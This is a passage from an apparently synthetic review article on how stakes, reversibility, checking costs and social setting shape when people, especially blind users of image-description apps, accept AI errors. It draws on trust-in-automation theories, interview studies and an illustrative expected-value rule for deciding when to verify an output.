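# When people accept AI errors: how stakes and social setting shape trust

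## What it means to accept an AI error

People who use artificial intelligence (AI) tools generally know that the tools make mistakes, and they keep using them for some purposes while refusing them for others. Engineers who study automation, philosophers who study trust and researchers in human–computer interaction have all described this pattern in different terms, and no one theory covers it. The term "contingent trust" fits all three accounts. It means trusting a system for a given task, at given stakes and in a given setting, rather than trusting the system as a whole.

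### One app, three tasks

A blind woman might use a phone app that describes photographs. She knows from long use that about one in twenty of its answers is wrong, whatever she photographs. On Monday evening the app identifies a tin as peaches, and she opens it, willing to eat pears if the app is wrong. On Tuesday she has a job interview, and the app describes her shirt and jacket as matching and business-casual. She half believes it, so she feels the fabric to make sure she has the right shirt, then sends her sister a picture. On Wednesday she uses the app to read the name and dose on a new prescription, but she takes nothing until a pharmacist has confirmed both by phone.

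The app had the same one-in-twenty chance of being wrong on all three days. But the wrong drug can do much more harm than the wrong fruit, so she would be unwise to treat the two risks alike.

The woman is fictional, but real users report similar habits. In *Say It My Way* (2026), a study of blind people asking an AI system about images, one participant relied on the app for food and clothing but went to a sighted person for medication. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (Sakib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interviewee who double-checks medicine but does not care whether a can holds Coke or Pepsi. Other users are less cautious about medication. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States who already used AI to describe images. About 69 per cent said they would mostly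 or always use AI alone to read a food label, and more than 45 per cent said the same of a medication label, although several of the tools carry warnings against this.

Blind users appear often in this research because their choices are unusually easy to observe. Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026) point out in *More Than Just Access* that most work on trust in automation assumes a user who can check an answer by looking at the object. If an AI wrongly identifies a tin as peaches, a sighted cook can glance at the tin and the error does no harm, but a blind cook has to act on the answer, find another way to check it, or do without.

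### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, a willingness to risk a loss because one expects the system to do well. *Humans, AI, and Context* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) traces most definitions in the field to two sources, a 1995 model of trust in organisations by Mayer and colleagues and *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004). Both definitions include vulnerability. When a person has nothing to lose, Kim and colleagues use the word "confidence" instead.

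Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or letting the system act. Trust often leads to reliance, but either can occur without the other. Kim and colleagues interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a free app that identifies birds from photographs and recordings. Most called it trustworthy, yet they checked individual identifications before believing them, and some rejected any they could not confirm. *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it* (Johnson, Lewis and colleagues, 2026), a study of disabled people and generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images), takes its title from the reverse case, reliance without trust. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists some reasons why people might use a system they do not trust, which include saving time, reducing their workload and exploring what it can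 do.

Philosophers have a stricter notion of trust, and some deny that it can apply to machines. On their view, trusting someone means counting on that person's motives or commitments, and since an AI system has neither, people can only rely on it. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) set out this objection in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* and reply that people may trust a system by way of its developers, and that AI systems are too unpredictable for plain reliance to describe the relationship well. The dispute matters less here because trust in the sense defined above requires an expectation and something to lose, but no belief about the machine's motives. Two other points from the philosophical literature do apply. First, trust is specific to a task, so a person may trust someone with one task but not the next. Second, the more evidence a person has, the less trust they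 need. Once the pharmacist has confirmed the dose, the woman can act on the label reading without trusting the app.

Accepting an error means continuing to use a system for a task while knowing that it has erred or expecting that it will. The woman accepts errors about tins, including those she never discovers, because she knows roughly how often they occur. A participant in *Say It My Way* relied on the app to read packages, assuming that it would not invent text. If the app did invent text, the participant would have missed the error without accepting it.

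### What changes from task to task

Stakes are what someone could lose by acting on a wrong output. In the earlier example of the tin of peaches, if the woman's husband were allergic to peaches and were going to share the dessert, the stakes would be higher, but the app and the photograph would be the same. A respondent in the survey by Garg and colleagues described nearly the same situation, in which a tool identified canned pears as canned peaches and the respondent's husband was severely allergic to peaches. Stakes are one part of risk. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) follows the US standards agency NIST in defining risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how bad its consequences would be.

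Severity is how bad a particular error was. Reading the medicine label is always a high-stakes task, but if the app garbles only the pharmacy's street address, the error is trivial. The error is serious if the app reads "6mg" as "8mg", an example from Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*. People have to judge the stakes beforehand but learn the severity afterwards, and Dey and colleagues note that people can't always tell in advance which request will matter.

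Reversibility is whether a person can undo the effect of an error, and how easily. It can differ even when the app, the error and the occasion are the same. Suppose the app is wrong about the interview shirt. If the woman has a spare in her bag, she loses five minutes changing in a washroom. If she doesn't, she sits through the interview in the wrong shirt.

Finding out whether an output is right can take time, effort and money, and can be socially uncomfortable. Some checks are quick and easy. In *Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024), interviewees told beans from corn by shaking the can, and one rejected the app's reading of a shirt's colour after feeling the material. Other checks are slower. Nearly half of Garg and colleagues' respondents needed two to four minutes to get the information they wanted about a single product from the tool they used most, so checking with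 a second tool could easily double the effort. One person interviewed by Sakib and colleagues takes three or four pictures from different angles and believes an answer that comes back three times. This guards against a bad photograph but is less effective when the model makes the same mistake every time.

Social setting covers who is watching, who is responsible, who else could help, and the consequences of being seen to make a mistake or ask for help. The app's opinion of the jacket matters more when the woman's sister is on a long flight than when she is in the next room, although the opinion is no better. Having other people around can also make it awkward to use the app. In *Everyday Uncertainty* (Tang, Abdolrahmani and colleagues, 2025), one participant said she would feel weird asking her phone what drink she was holding when the people around her could simply tell her.

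Tang and colleagues found that their 20 blind interviewees looked for an answer that was "good enough". What counted as good enough depended on safety, whether they could recover from a mistake, and the time, mental effort and social awkwardness involved. Tang and colleagues call the underlying attitude "everyday uncertainty", a routine scepticism towards AI help, human help and information itself. Including human help matters because a sister helping to choose a jacket has her own taste, and a pharmacist can misread a screen. Checking with a person therefore replaces one chance of error with another, usually smaller one.

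### Why one score is not enough

The woman could truthfully say on Monday that she trusts the app and on Wednesday that she does not. A rating scale does not solve the problem. If she gives the app seven out of seven for tins, four for clothes and one for medicines, her average is four, the same as that of someone who gives it four for everything, but the two will behave quite differently with medicines. Lee and See had already warned that reliance on automation is "not a simple binary process", since people can use a system in part or in some of its modes.

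A trust score also doesn't show whether people rely on a system at the right moments. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that tried to measure this directly. Studies usually record whether participants accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Accepting incorrect advice counts as over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice counts as under-reliance.

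That scoring works in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows the answers, but it fits everyday use less well. Under it, the woman over-relies whenever the tin turns out to hold pears, even though an occasional wrong tin is too minor to justify the time it would take to check every one. For everyday use, it makes more sense to define over-reliance as acting on outputs one should have checked or refused, and under-reliance as refusing outputs one should have used. For example, she would be under-relying if she ignored the app's reading of a soup tin because it was once wrong about a shirt.

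Calibration is the match between how far a person relies on a system and how reliable it is for that task. This standard is necessary but incomplete. The app is equally reliable for tins, clothes and medicines, so if the woman considered only calibration, she would rely on it equally for all three. Algorithm aversion, which psychologists named in 2015, is the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the alternative. A user who stops using the app for medicine labels after it misreads one is not averse in this sense if the pharmacist does better.

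### How AI tools fail

In a fabrication, often called a hallucination, the system produces content with no basis in the facts or the picture. Ibrahim and colleagues cite lawyers who filed a court brief containing six cases that a language model had made up, and Chen and colleagues mention a model that described an empty picture frame as holding a family photograph. In a misreading, the system wrongly describes something that is there. Garg and colleagues' respondents had encountered green beans identified as spark plugs and garlic powder identified as turmeric. Anyone holding the bag of beans would notice the first error, but a cook could well believe the second and use the wrong spice.

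Sometimes the system misunderstands the request and correctly answers a different question. One person interviewed by Sakib and colleagues wanted to know about one item and got a description of the whole room. Omissions are a similar problem. A respondent to Garg and colleagues' survey wanted the colour of a lipstick and got everything on the packaging except the colour. Accurate captions that left out critical information were the most frequent problem in that survey, averaging 3.8 on a six-point frequency scale, compared with 2.7 for captions that were entirely made up.

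A refusal is easier to notice than a wrong answer, but the user still has to rephrase, find a person to ask, or give up. One person interviewed by Tang and colleagues reported that an app would not describe a bathroom until he explained that he was worried about bumps on the floor.

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks such as filling in a form or making a purchase, can also take the wrong action. Sakib and colleagues argue that an error in step two of a ten-step task may carry through to an irreversible result before a blind user knows about it. They base this argument on how agents work rather than on their interviews, which covered identifying objects and supporting decisions. The concern is still plausible, because a sighted volunteer can read a label for the user but cannot take back a message the agent has already sent.

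Better models have reduced these failures but not eliminated them. Garg and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 1,859 product photographs taken by blind people. The best model identified the product correctly in 98 per cent of the clear pictures and 75 per cent of those with blur, poor framing, rotation or similar flaws. Sighted people could recognise the products in the flawed pictures, so stronger models released since then may well do better on them. A real app's reliability depends on the photograph, so the example's constant error rate of one in twenty is a simplification.

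In a more recent paper, from September 2026, Dey and colleagues interviewed 19 blind and low-vision users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other current tools. They still encountered errors, which could be stated as confidently as correct answers. One participant caught a wrong measurement, given without any sign of uncertainty, only because they already knew the subject. Reviewing earlier work, *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) reports that blind users who believed a recognition tool was right were almost as certain of its wrong outputs as of its right ones. In a survey of 960 people in the United States, Li and colleagues found that familiarity with hallucinations was widespread, but this general awareness is of limited help because people can know that some answers are false without knowing which ones.

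### Kinds of evidence

Interviews can explain why someone phones the pharmacist to check a medicine label but doesn't check the label on a tin. However, six or twenty volunteers cannot show how common that is. Surveys can measure how many people say they would use AI alone for a medicine label, or how many errors they say they would put up with, but people may act differently when they have the bottle in hand.

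Experiments can show causes because the researcher changes one thing, such as the consequences of a mistake, and keeps the rest the same. But participants often have little to lose, and by the definitions Kim and colleagues use, a trust rating from someone who faces no loss measures confidence rather than trust. Usage records show behaviour directly, including behaviour that people forget or would rather not admit. But they seldom show why people acted as they did, and a log that ends with the app's answer does not show whether the user then shook the tin to check it.

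## Theories that make trust depend on the situation

The woman in the example uses the same app, with the same error rate, in three different ways. A theory of trust could explain this by her opinion of the app, the risk she sees in each task, or the people and institutions she can fall back on. Most of the older theories are about managers and employees, or pilots and plant operators, so they need some adjustment to apply to a photo app or a chatbot.

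### Weighing trust against risk

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines one person's trust in another at work as a willingness to be vulnerable to them, whether or not one can monitor them. This willingness depends on how trusting the person is in general and on the other person's perceived ability, benevolence (wishing the truster well) and integrity (keeping to principles the truster accepts). The paper gives the example of a junior employee considering a mentor. If the employee confessed mistakes, a very able mentor with no attachment to the employee might use the confession to help the company at the employee's expense. A kind mentor who doesn't know how the company works could do as much damage by telling the wrong people.

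Mayer and colleagues separate being willing to take a risk from actually taking one, and in their model stakes affect the second. A person compares their trust in someone with the risk they perceive in the situation, and acts only if the trust is greater. A supervisor might therefore let an employee handle a small account but not the firm's largest, while trusting the employee equally in both cases. Perceived risk here covers only the possible gains and losses that have nothing to do with the particular person, so that doubts about the employee do not count twice, as both low trust and high risk.

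The same comparison explains the woman's choices that week. Her trust in the app is greater than the risk of opening the wrong tin but less than the risk of taking the wrong drug. If this is right, raising the stakes should change what people do with a system without changing how capable they think it is.

In the model, other people are part of the context, which includes the balance of power and the alternatives available to the truster. An employee may work smoothly with a colleague they distrust if a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. Mayer and colleagues call this cooperation without trust and say that a lack of alternatives can also produce it. So some apparent trust in AI should disappear once people are free to choose. If a hospital requires its nurses to follow a tool's recommendations, their compliance is weak evidence of what they think of the tool.

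The model is not straightforward to apply to software, because Mayer and colleagues restrict trust to parties who seem to act with a will of their own. In their sense, a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. Kim and colleagues still used the model to study a bird identification app. They treated deciding to use the app as the risky step and accepting a particular identification as a separate judgement about the outcome. This distinction is useful for AI tools because a person can keep using an app while rejecting many of its identifications.

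In *Trust Us*, Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) compare this model with Lee and See's, which treats trust as an attitude rather than a willingness. They argue that the two models fit together because people's willingness results from weighing their attitude against the perceived risk. For example, a driver can sincerely say she trusts her navigation system and still stay on her usual route. Wisniewski and colleagues include how the usual route is likely to turn out in the perceived risk, so the driver is comparing two imperfect options. If an accident has blocked every lane ahead, even a mediocre navigation system may be worth following.

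### Relying on the right things

Engineers began studying trust because operators used automation too much or too little. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call the first "misuse" and the second "disuse". Misuse can lead people to monitor a system badly. Disuse often starts with false alarms, which are hard to avoid when the event being detected is rare. Suppose that one reading in a thousand shows a real fault, and that an alarm catches 99 per cent of faults but also sounds for 1 per cent of normal readings. In 100,000 readings it will sound correctly 99 times and falsely 999 times. An operator who ignores every alarm will be right about ten times out of eleven, but will miss the 99 faults that the alarm caught.

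Parasuraman and Riley list risk among the influences on people's use of automation, along with trust and mental workload, but they warn that these factors interact and that people differ too much for easy prediction. Their most distinctive idea is "abuse", in which designers and managers automate a job without proper regard for how people will perform in the role that remains. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse. On this view, retraining an operator who ignores alarms may accomplish little if the fault lies with whoever set the alarm's threshold.

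In Lee and See's model, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust helps to shape an intention to rely on the system, and the intention may or may not lead to action. Perceived risk, workload, self-confidence and the effort of using the system also affect this intention. Once the intention is formed, a lack of time or a mistake in setting up the system can still prevent someone from using it. So if a system takes too much effort to use, a person might not use it even though they trust it. A more recent model by Alarcon and Capiola (2025), in *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence*, keeps the general sequence and likewise treats trust as only one of the attitudes that affect behaviour.

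Lee and See are best known for describing how well people's trust matches what a system can do. Their account includes calibration, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between better and worse systems. If someone trusts an app that is right 99 per cent of the time hardly more than one that is right 70 per cent of the time, their trust has poor resolution. Specificity can be functional or temporal. If an app reads print well but judges colours badly, a user with high functional specificity trusts it to read labels but not to identify the colour of a shirt. If it does worse in dim light, a user with high temporal specificity trusts it less in the evening.

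Some of the experiments that Lee and See review suggest that people can make such distinctions. When one automatic controller in a simulated plant developed a fault, operators lost trust in that controller but not in similar controllers that worked independently. Operators also lost more trust after a small fault with unpredictable effects than after a large but constant one, probably because they could learn to compensate for a constant error.

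But specificity, like calibration, cannot explain why the woman treats three equally reliable answers differently. In Lee and See's model, the difference would have to come from perceived risk and the other influences on her intention. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a critical review, notes that most citations of Lee and See concern calibration and related distinctions rather than this part of the model. Wisniewski and colleagues show that context matters because a driver may judge the navigation system's reliability perfectly and still make the wrong choice, if she underrates her own knowledge of the roads or is too afraid of arriving late. They therefore call trust appropriate when a person makes the decision that the actual risks justify.

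Lee and See's model also predicts that a person's history with a system will affect how much they trust it. People learn what automation can do mainly by relying on it, so someone who starts out suspicious may never collect the evidence that would change their mind. Slightly different first impressions can therefore lead one person to use a system constantly and another not to use it at all. This assumes that users can find out how the system performed. A blind cook who never discovers that the system mistook turmeric for garlic powder can't learn from that error.

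Other people can supply some of the missing evidence. Lee and See point out that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the profession. Gossip can have a similar effect. People respond more slowly to warnings after a run of false alarms, but in one experiment Lee and See review, a rumour that understated how common false alarms were counteracted the delay.

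Responsibility may matter too. Lee and See describe a study by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some could delegate to an automatic controller, while others believed they were delegating to another operator but were actually using the same controller. Trust was more closely related to delegation when participants knew the partner was a machine. This may be because participants thought they would share responsibility with a human partner but keep all of it if they delegated to a machine. If so, people may treat a machine and a colleague differently even when both make the same mistakes equally often.

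### Does risk change trust itself?

Mayer and colleagues, like Lee and See, treat risk as affecting behaviour alongside trust. Hoff and Bashir's 2015 model, based on a review of automation experiments, treats risk as one of the factors that shape trust itself. The model has three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation across systems and settings. Situational trust varies with the circumstances. According to *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024), these include the level of risk, the difficulty of the task, and the person's workload, mood and self-confidence at the time. Learned trust comes from knowledge and experience. *Trust Calibration in IDEs* (2024), which applies the model to programming tools, divides learned trust into the trust people bring to their first use, based on things such as a brand's reputation, and the trust they develop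 as they use the tool.

The two theories lead to different predictions. Suppose researchers ask the woman to rate her trust in the app just before she opens the tin, and again just before she reads the medicine label. According to Mayer and colleagues, she could give the same rating both times and still phone the pharmacist about the medicine. According to Hoff and Bashir, the rating itself may fall. Researchers who recorded only the phone call could not tell which theory was right. Hoff and Bashir's model also implies that she might trust the app less on a bad day, even for the same tin.

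In Hoff and Bashir's model, other people influence trust before first use, through the system's reputation. Appearance and communication style affect trust only if they change how well people think the system performs, so a friendlier voice should make no difference by itself. If it did, that would fit better with Lee and See's view that trust is ultimately an emotional response, which careful reasoning influences but does not control.

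Kim and colleagues summarise a narrower view from Jacovi and colleagues (2021), in which trusting an AI system means believing that it will uphold a particular contract. An app might have one contract to read printed text exactly as it appears and another to say whether two garments match. A user can believe that it will uphold the first but not the second. If the app then describes a green jacket as brown, she has no reason to doubt its reading of a soup tin, because it has not broken the contract to read text.

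Her mood and the seriousness of the task give her no reason to change her mind about whether the app will keep a given contract. Stakes could still affect which contract she needs. For tins, it may be enough that the app is usually right, but for medicines she would want it never to guess at a dose. Other people help determine what the contract covers. When a developer warns users not to rely on a tool for medication, the contract does not cover that use, even for a user who relies on it anyway.

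Jacovi and colleagues also distinguish "warranted" from unwarranted trust. Trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness caused it. If the woman trusts the app because its voice sounds confident, her trust is unwarranted even when the app is accurate. Warranted trust should decline if the app gets worse, but hers could last as long as the voice still sounded confident.

### Trusting the people around the tool

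The theories so far mostly concern one person and one system, but sociotechnical accounts treat other people as part of what a person trusts. In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) summarise the view that people trust an AI system together with the surrounding institutions, professionals and ways of holding someone accountable. Workers often keep this arrangement working by interpreting the system's outputs, disputing them or making up for their faults. The app helped the woman decide what to ask, but when she takes her medicine, she is trusting a pharmacist, the pharmacy's records and the rules of a licensed profession.

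Lee and See's example of the engineers comes close to this, but they treat a profession's rules as evidence about how well an engineer will perform, whereas in the sociotechnical account, being able to hold someone responsible matters in its own right. Suppose two clinics use the same diagnostic tool with the same published error rate, but only one has a doctor who reviews each result and a procedure for complaints. The sociotechnical account predicts that people will trust that clinic more, and that abolishing its complaints procedure would reduce their trust even if everyone knew the tool remained just as accurate.

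On this account, distrust of an accurate system can also be reasonable. Amugongo and colleagues note that people who have experienced surveillance, discrimination or exclusion may have good reason to reject an AI system that meets every formal standard. A person who avoids a welfare agency's chatbot might believe its answers are correct but fear what the agency will do with the questions. This would count as disuse in Parasuraman and Riley's categories, but the person may be judging the agency correctly.

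Amugongo and colleagues go further and argue that trust in AI is a moral relationship. They draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become who they are through their relationships with others. They cite Cornelius Ewuoso, who argues that opaque medical AI leaves gaps between the system, the clinician and the patient in what each knows, who is responsible, and whether the patient can make an informed decision. A technical explanation of the output helps with these problems but does not solve them. Amugongo and colleagues illustrate their position with cases from healthcare and education, but they do not test whether their design principles increase trust.

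In *The User-In-Context Framework*, Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) try to map everything that affects how people respond to chatbots. They adapt the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner's theory of human development, which places a person within widening circles of influence. Their version puts the user and the chatbot at the centre. The first circle is the immediate setting, including whether the conversation is private, public or part of a group. The next circles are the connections between settings, such as home and work, then the decisions of companies and regulators, and then the wider culture. The final layer is time, which includes routines and memorable failures. A student might use a chatbot freely at home but hide it at school, where teachers disapprove, even though it answers equally well in both places.

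Fabes and colleagues point out that theories of trust in automation grew up around systems with limited tasks and measurable outputs. A chatbot with a memory adapts to its user, so it may respond differently at the five-hundredth exchange than at the tenth, partly because of how that person has used it. A company can also change the underlying model without telling anyone. A user's trust may therefore rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with their original impression, and they may not know why. The older theories allow trust to change with experience, but they do not account for users changing the system through their own habits.

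The framework is weaker on stakes, because its list of factors includes the user's goals but not the consequences of an error. Fabes and colleagues call it a heuristic and say that the boundaries between the layers are fuzzy. It gives researchers a good list of things to record, but it rarely predicts which will matter most or whether each will raise or lower trust.

### A rule for when to check

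Mayer and colleagues propose that people compare trust with risk, but they give no common unit for the two. A simple calculation can supply one. The rule below is an illustration with invented numbers.

Let p be the probability that an output is wrong. Let V be the value of acting on a right answer, L the loss from acting on a wrong one, and c the cost of a check that always detects an error. The person has three options, with these average values:

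- Using the output without checking is worth (1 − p)V − pL.
- Checking first is worth (1 − p)V − c, because the person pays for the check every time but never acts on a wrong answer.
- Refusing to use the output is worth 0.

The first two differ only in their last terms, so unchecked use is better than checking whenever pL, the average loss a check would prevent, is less than c, the value given up to check. Refusal is best when both other options have negative value.

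The woman's app is wrong one time in twenty, so p is 0.05 throughout. For the interview, suppose her sister is on a flight and the only person she can ask about the jacket is a neighbour she barely knows. Asking the neighbour takes 1 unit of effort and causes 3 units of embarrassment.

| Task | V | L | c | Use unchecked | Check first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tin | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.85 | −0.05 | Use unchecked |
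| Medicine | 20 | 5,000 | 5 | −231 | 14 | Check |
| Interview clothes, embarrassed to ask | 10 | 40 | 4 | 7.5 | 5.5 | Use unchecked |
| Interview clothes, not embarrassed | 10 | 40 | 1 | 7.5 | 8.5 | Check |

With the medicine, the average loss from unchecked use is 250, compared with only 5 for a phone call. If the pharmacy is closed and no other check exists, she should leave the medicine alone, since 0 is better than −231. She could reasonably skip the call only if the app misread fewer than one label in a thousand. With the tin, checking is never worthwhile given these values. She should keep opening tins unchecked unless the app is wrong more than a third of the time, in which case she would do better to ignore the app.

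The clothes example shows how much the social setting can matter. The app, the photograph and the interview are the same in both rows, but she should ask once she no longer finds it awkward, because c is then lower. A spare shirt in her bag would make a mistake easier to reverse, which might reduce L from 40 to 5. The average loss would then be 0.25, so checking would not be worth the effort even if c were only 1.

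The calculation assumes that a check only reveals the error. A pharmacist can usually also supply the right dose, so checking is worth V − c. This makes checking a little more attractive, but the four best choices stay the same.

### Where the rule falls short

People rarely know the error rate p, and Wisniewski and colleagues make the general point that the person deciding usually does not know the actual risk. If the woman wrongly believed that the app misread only one medicine label in 2,000, she would estimate her average loss at 2.5, less than the loss from making the phone call, and would take the medicine unchecked. Misjudging the error rate for tins would do her almost no harm, so knowing the rate matters most where the stakes are highest. The rate can also change from one photograph to the next. If a blurred picture of the jacket raised p to 0.25, the average loss would be 10, and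 she should ask the neighbour despite the embarrassment.

Checks can also fail, which is one reason everyday uncertainty extends to human help. Suppose a check on the medicine catches only nine errors in ten. One wrong label in 200 would still get through, at an average loss of 25, and checked use would be worth 19 − 25 − 5, or −11. She should then refuse, or find a better check. With these numbers, checked use is worthwhile only if the check catches more than about 94 per cent of errors.

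Refusing to use the app may also harm her. If missing the dose would mean a loss of 300, unchecked use at −231 is the better of two bad options when the pharmacy is closed. Someone who saw only her behaviour might conclude that she trusted the app with her life. Amugongo and colleagues emphasise that many people encounter AI systems in this position, with little choice and little recourse if something goes wrong.

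The rule also doesn't specify whose losses to count. A care worker might use the app to read a client's medicine label. If the worst the worker expects is a reprimand worth 50, the worker's average loss is 2.5, which is less than the cost of a phone call. Once the client's possible loss of 5,000 is counted, the phone call is worth making. A manager who removes a second check to save wages can make the same calculation on a larger scale, with the losses falling on staff and patients.

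Blame is even harder to quantify. The example counted embarrassment as a loss of 3, which may be close enough for a brief awkward moment. Blame depends on who made the decision, what they should have known and what others in their position would have done. A nurse who skips a required double check has failed in a duty even if the dose turns out to be right, and being willing to take the blame does not make up for it. Fear of blame could lead one nurse to check everything twice and another to follow the machine so that they can cite its advice afterwards. Amugongo and colleagues would object to the whole calculation, since they follow relational ethics in denying that trust reduces to rational choice or calculated risk.

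One reply is that the rule is a standard for judging reliance and does not need to describe how people think. Lee and See accept that expected-value calculations can show how much trust would be justified, but doubt that trust develops that way, because even experts seldom calculate consciously or compare every option. People mostly use habits and categories. A habit such as "always phone about medicines" leads the woman to the right choice without any arithmetic. The rule explains why that habit is good and why "always phone about tins" would not be.

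A standard also helps to identify what went wrong. In *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002) distinguish three kinds of mistake: not realising that there is an alternative, misjudging what the options are worth, and knowingly choosing the worse one. A user who takes the wrong pill might not have known that pharmacists answer such questions by phone, might have thought the app never misread labels, or might have known that phoning was the better choice but been in a hurry. Each mistake needs a different remedy.

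Lee and See mention a proposal by Neville Moray that operators who seem complacent may be monitoring about as often as they should, given the effort monitoring takes and how rarely the system fails. Such operators will still miss an occasional failure, so a miss alone doesn't prove over-reliance.

The reply works well against the first two objections, since p can be estimated better and the formula can be extended to account for imperfect checks. It is less effective against the cases of the care worker and the nurse, which concern what the standard should include. Someone has to decide whose losses count, and which checks are obligatory however burdensome they are, before applying the formula. Designers would also have difficulty using the rule to decide when an app should ask for confirmation. The app may recognise a tin of peaches, but it has no record that the woman's husband is allergic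 to them unless somebody enters it.

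## Interviews with blind users of AI tools

Many blind people use AI descriptions every day, and errors they cannot see can injure them or embarrass them in front of others. Blind people have spent years dealing with unreliable software and human help, so most have had reason to work out which mistakes they can accept. Researchers have asked them about this since at least 2016, first about navigation aids and later about chatbots and apps that describe photographs.

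### Which errors people accept

*Not All Errors are Created Equal* (2016) notes that navigation aids for large buildings make errors that engineers can't entirely remove. It reports an online survey of 41 blind people, part of an effort to learn how designers could reduce the effect of those errors. Abdolrahmani, Easley and colleagues (2017), in *Embracing Errors*, then studied how context affects which navigation errors people accept. According to the summary in *Misfitting With AI*, blind people accepted low-risk errors but not errors that could stigmatise them, such as confusing the signs for the men's and women's bathrooms. They would guard against those by asking a sighted person or using their own mobility skills.

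Walking into the wrong bathroom is the standard example of an error that blind users refuse to accept. It rarely injures anyone, and a person can undo it by walking out, but it is serious because other people see it happen. A designer who ranked errors by physical danger alone would put it near the bottom.

Adnin and Das (2024), in *I look at it as the king of knowledge*, interviewed 19 blind people about chatbots and Be My AI, a feature of the Be My Eyes phone app that describes photographs. They concluded that people decide whether to check an answer by considering its context, the stakes, how easily they can verify it and how believable it seems. Participants were more careful with answers about health or money, and with anything they would use at work or publish. Stakes also varied within a context. For example, someone cooking from a packet has more reason to check the allergens or the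 expiry date than the heating time.

These considerations can conflict. People may check an answer that sounds right if the stakes are high, and may accept one that sounds slightly wrong if no sighted helper is available.

Believability is the least reliable guide of the four. Participants often didn't check an answer when nothing in it seemed odd, but a long, detailed description can be more convincing than a short one without being more accurate. One participant saw no need to check facts when a tool cited its sources, but Adnin and Das point to research showing that the sources AI tools cite often don't support the answer.

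This sense of oddness can be imprecise, as participants' responses to one photograph supplied by the researchers show. Be My AI described a man walking with a white cane in his left hand, a dog's leash in his right, and a guide dog, which it identified as a Rottweiler. Three participants doubted the breed because Rottweilers rarely work as guide dogs. Their suspicion was reasonable, but the errors Adnin and Das list are that the cane and leash were in the opposite hands and that nothing in the picture showed the dog was a guide dog. One of the three asked for proof that it was, and Be My AI replied that it had assumed so because of the cane. His doubt about the breed led him to a real error, but he could not have discovered the swapped hands from general knowledge about dogs.

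### Using an answer that is partly wrong

Tang and colleagues looked at what people do with an answer they already expect to be flawed. Their lead author interviewed 20 blind adults in the United States by video call between April and September 2024. All used screen readers, programs that read the screen aloud. Before the interviews, Abdolrahmani, a blind co-author who had led the 2017 navigation study, recorded his own conversations with ChatGPT and Be My AI about household matters and noted what he had wanted from them. The team used his logs to decide what to ask. They analysed the logs and interviews by reflexive thematic analysis, in which researchers label passages of a transcript and gradually group them into themes.

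Tang and colleagues describe four practices that make up everyday uncertainty. People take useful cues from faulty output, treat what they learn as provisional, compare the interpretations of different people and tools, and adjust to the "politics of access", the rules and social relations that determine who gets to know what.

One man used AI descriptions to choose photographs to post online. In his experience, the tools usually got the main subject right, even when they got details wrong. He didn't mind if the AI mistook a palm for another tree, because he only wanted to know whether the picture showed scenery or people.

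Another man would ask Gemini to summarise the US national strategy on a given subject. He reckoned that half the links it gave him were wrong or dead, but the answer included the official terms he needed, which he then searched for on Google. Several participants similarly used ChatGPT to outline long documents. One of them always read the article afterwards because he did not entirely believe the outline.

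In these cases, the accuracy of the part a person uses matters more than the accuracy of the whole answer. Someone who wanted the links would find a tool with so many bad ones useless. This man would find it hard to say in a survey how much error he would tolerate from Gemini, because he tolerates a lot in the links and probably much less in the keywords.

Faulty output is riskier when a person is about to act on it. One participant was about to microwave a packet of macaroni and cheese when Seeing AI, Microsoft's app for reading text and identifying objects, called it a hot pie. He noticed the mistake in time and told the interviewer that you have to trust your instinct. But interviews can only collect errors that people eventually noticed, so they make instinct look more reliable than it is.

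Abdolrahmani's own logs include an error that he missed at first. He asked Be My AI to describe a radiator's control panel, then tested the descriptions by switching the buttons on and off and rewording his questions. When he later checked with his partner, he learned that the app had kept reporting things that weren't there, including a green power button when the button was unlit. He called this a turning point, after which he could not fully trust the results. He had been more careful than most people would be about a radiator, but wrong answers can still pass such tests because a user who can't see the panel can only check whether the answers are consistent and plausible.

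Treating information as provisional works better when there is time to correct it. The man with the macaroni had only the few seconds it takes to close a microwave door. Abdolrahmani had longer when he used ChatGPT to learn what fascia, soffits and eaves were and how they fitted together. He treated what he learned as tentative and refined it several days later when he spoke to a roof repairer. An error would have done him little harm in the meantime.

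What people learn about a tool can also go out of date. One woman asked her sighted friends to choose their three favourite photographs and explain why, so she would know what to ask Be My AI about how her own pictures looked. She still could not be sure her methods would keep working, because the models seemed to change almost daily.

### Other people as a source

Participants did not regard sighted people as a neutral standard for judging the AI. One man complained that sighted people fuss over precision and will describe a room as an "oval-like square". Others found that even partners and parents left things out or added strong opinions. The AI's descriptions were also slanted, and might call any sofa cosy and an ordinary back garden breathtaking. One woman worried that a tool might describe the everyday clothes of one culture as a costume.

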